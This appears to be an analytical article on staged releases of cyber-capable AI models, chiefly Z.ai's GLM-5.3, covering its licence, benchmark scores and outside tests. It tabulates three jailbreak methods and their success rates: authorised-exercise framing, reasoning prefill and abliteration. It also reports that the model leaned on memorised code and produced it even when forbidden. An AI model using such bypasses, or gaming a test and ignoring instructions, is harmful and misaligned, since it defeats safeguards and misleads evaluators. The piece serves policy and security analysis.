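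Anthropic instead gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

That is Anthropic's own count of flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed. Attackers can exploit a flaw until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. If makers fixed 70% of the flaws and 80% of the affected machines received each fix, only 56% of the exposure would be gone.

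Anthropic widened access in June with Fable 5 and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for a few partners. Both models were suspended three days later, which at least confirmed that a hosted release stage can be reversed.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed the model as its first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one step above the "High" level that gpt-oss had to stay below. It therefore reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers, and the version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests.

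The channels opened in order of how well OpenAI knew the customers. OpenAI began with selected organisations on September 3 and planned to add paying ChatGPT users, its own API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock over the following days. SpaceX's code editor, formerly Cursor, got the model only in December, but that delay came from the dispute over the editor's ownership. OpenAI also planned to loosen the cyber safeguards for more users through its Daybreak programme, which uses identity tiers.

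Astra's abilities explain some of this caution. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete nine of ten simulated attack scenarios. It is harder to establish how much the restrictions on the public version achieve, because the description of them comes from OpenAI.

### GLM-5.3 as a hosted model

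Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on August 14, 2026. It said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after running more safety tests and strengthening safeguards.

The model has the same base as GLM-5.2. All its improvements came from further training, in which the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai was thus trying to make it better at finding flaws. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, cyber capability then developed "faster than we expected", with the largest gains in turning flaws into attacks. The card gives these scores:

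| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead on CyberGym could easily be due to chance, because Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks only once. The improvement on ExploitBench is far too large to be due to chance, although GLM-5.3 remained well behind the two closed models.

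During the hosted stage, programmers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API, development environment and subscriptions, which started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that the most sensitive cyber functions were at first limited to selected partners and verified users.

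Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the last of these protections comes with the weights. The other two run on Z.ai's servers, so any improvements the company made to them in those two weeks could protect only its own service. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the launch that it wouldn't be able to control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public.

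*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly delay open weights for safety reasons. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a detached observer, but the precedent still seems important. The plan was weak because Z.ai announced a date but doesn't seem to have said which test result would have made it withhold the weights.

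### The weights and the licence

Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face on August 28, two weeks after the launch. It had released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion weights, a day earlier under the permissive MIT licence.

The larger model has its own licence. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it as close to the MIT licence because it lets people use, change, fine-tune, share and sell the model. However, a company that sells access to models or fine-tuning as a service must pass a safety review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works.

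The clause is an unusual attempt to keep some influence over the companies that host GLM-5.3. It requires the largest cloud companies to get Z.ai's approval, but they already screen requests and close accounts. Small hosts with no abuse team and criminals with private copies fall far below its threshold, so as a safety measure it targets the wrong companies. It may be more valuable as a way for Z.ai to bargain with the biggest potential resellers.

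Hardware keeps out fewer people than the model's size suggests. Cornelißen notes that a compressed 467-gigabyte copy just fits into an Apple Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000. The model would probably run slowly, but that may not matter to an attacker who can leave it running overnight.

### What outside testers found

In its September 17 assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the US frontier. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, points out that the comparison included some US models that only vetted users could access. In one respect, then, the gap was smaller than four months, because most people had never had access to the models that were ahead.

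Anthropic's tests followed on September 29. On ExploitBench, whose tasks involve flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built end-to-end exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference could easily be due to chance. These rates don't conflict with Z.ai's score of 54.4, which also includes partial progress towards an exploit.

A second, internal benchmark tested whether models could take full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while the open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Four successes are too few for a precise ranking, but Kimi K3's score is consistent with a joint test by CAISI and the UK's AISI in July, when it failed to run arbitrary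 code on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Open-weight models seem to have acquired this skill within about a month.

Anthropic also had researchers work with GLM-5.3 on real software in isolated environments. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The model worked for about a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The smaller Flash model combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40.

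The tests of the safeguards need more careful reading. GLM-5.3 refused an openly malicious request. The researchers then tried three ways around this:

| Method | Share of attempts in which GLM-5.3 engaged | Who can use the method |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the attack as an authorised security exercise | 64% | Anyone who can send a prompt |
| Writing the beginning of the model's reasoning, so that it continues from there | 92% | Anyone who runs the model, or whose host allows it |
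| Abliteration, which edits refusals out of the weights | 100% | Anyone with the weights |

Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. That comparison is fair for the first method, and it reflects badly on Z.ai's safety training. It isn't valid for abliteration, which requires access to a model's weights, because outsiders don't have Claude's. The 100% figure is a consequence of publishing any model whose main remaining safeguard is its training. Other developers had posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, so Anthropic's version gave attackers nothing they couldn't already find.

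Irregular's October results support the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 simulated attacks the firm gave it and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Astra's nine out of ten came from a different set of tests, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

In a separate test, Irregular also found a reason to distrust some benchmark scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot the change, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. The model repeatedly wrote out memorised code even when Irregular forbade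 it. Closed models also rely on memory in this way, so the problem affects their scores in the comparison as well as Z.ai's.

In an evaluation published on October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The finding agrees with Z.ai's claim.

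### The interests of both companies

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, keeps its own weights private and was preparing to go public. A report that a cheap, downloadable rival model is dangerous helps its business and supports its call for governments to test such models. OpenAI has similar interests, and its president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Tom's Hardware was unimpressed by the abliteration result, since altered open-weight models are common, and stressed how much computing power GLM-5.3 needs.

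Anthropic's findings on capability are nevertheless believable, because government testers in two countries and Irregular reached broadly compatible conclusions. The exact bypass rates have less support because nobody else seems to have repeated Anthropic's measurements, though the lack of refusals in Irregular's tests suggests that the safeguards are weak.

Z.ai has a commercial interest too, since a warning that a model is almost too good at hacking also advertises the model. The company's shares had risen more than 2,000% between its stock market listing in January and late June, though they fell 3.6% on the day of this warning. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings, The Straits Times reports.

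Z.ai mainly argues that defenders need open models. It said its GLM models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan other projects. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* cautions that these are Z.ai's own results and that nobody has independently certified them. The argument is still a good one. Glasswing helped the organisations that Anthropic chose, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may be unable to join such a scheme. Hosted models can also refuse legitimate work, as US frontier models did when Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can also benefit from GLM-5.3.

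Cornelißen doubts that the release helps attackers as much as the headlines suggest, since anyone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. But Cornelißen recognises that a provider can block requests to a hosted model and not to a private copy.

### What the stages bought

Mythos Preview's restricted release gave defenders the clearest head start. For the 143 days between its announcement and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, Glasswing's partners could look for flaws while attackers had no downloadable model of similar ability. Anthropic can't take credit for how long Z.ai took to catch up, but an unguarded release in April would have let attackers use the model during those months too.

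Z.ai's delay added only 14 days. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, 53 of the 2,436 flaws were public at the launch, and Z.ai kept the rest confidential and notified the affected projects. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Two weeks may have been enough for some urgent fixes, but hardly for most, let alone for users to install them.

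Z.ai could have learned more from the hosted stage. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights were released, Anthropic published its own after 32 days, and Irregular and the Japanese institute published their evaluations later still, all too late to affect the release. Z.ai did work with selected security partners during the two weeks, but it hasn't shown that their findings could have changed its decision. Waiting for CAISI's assessment would have extended the hosted stage from two weeks to about five. In the meantime, Z.ai could have given the testers private copies of the weights so they could also examine versions without refusals.

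**Stronger safeguards.** Z.ai says that it strengthened the model's safeguards before publishing it. No one has published a comparison of how the August 14 and August 28 versions respond to the same attacks, and Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. Simple prompts still got past the published model's refusals in most of Anthropic's attempts.

Some commentators think all of this only postpones the problem. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. That is a reason to use the delay to secure those systems, which takes time. For Astra, the delay may be short. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as AISI measured in July, people could download a model with Astra's abilities sometime between January and April 2027.
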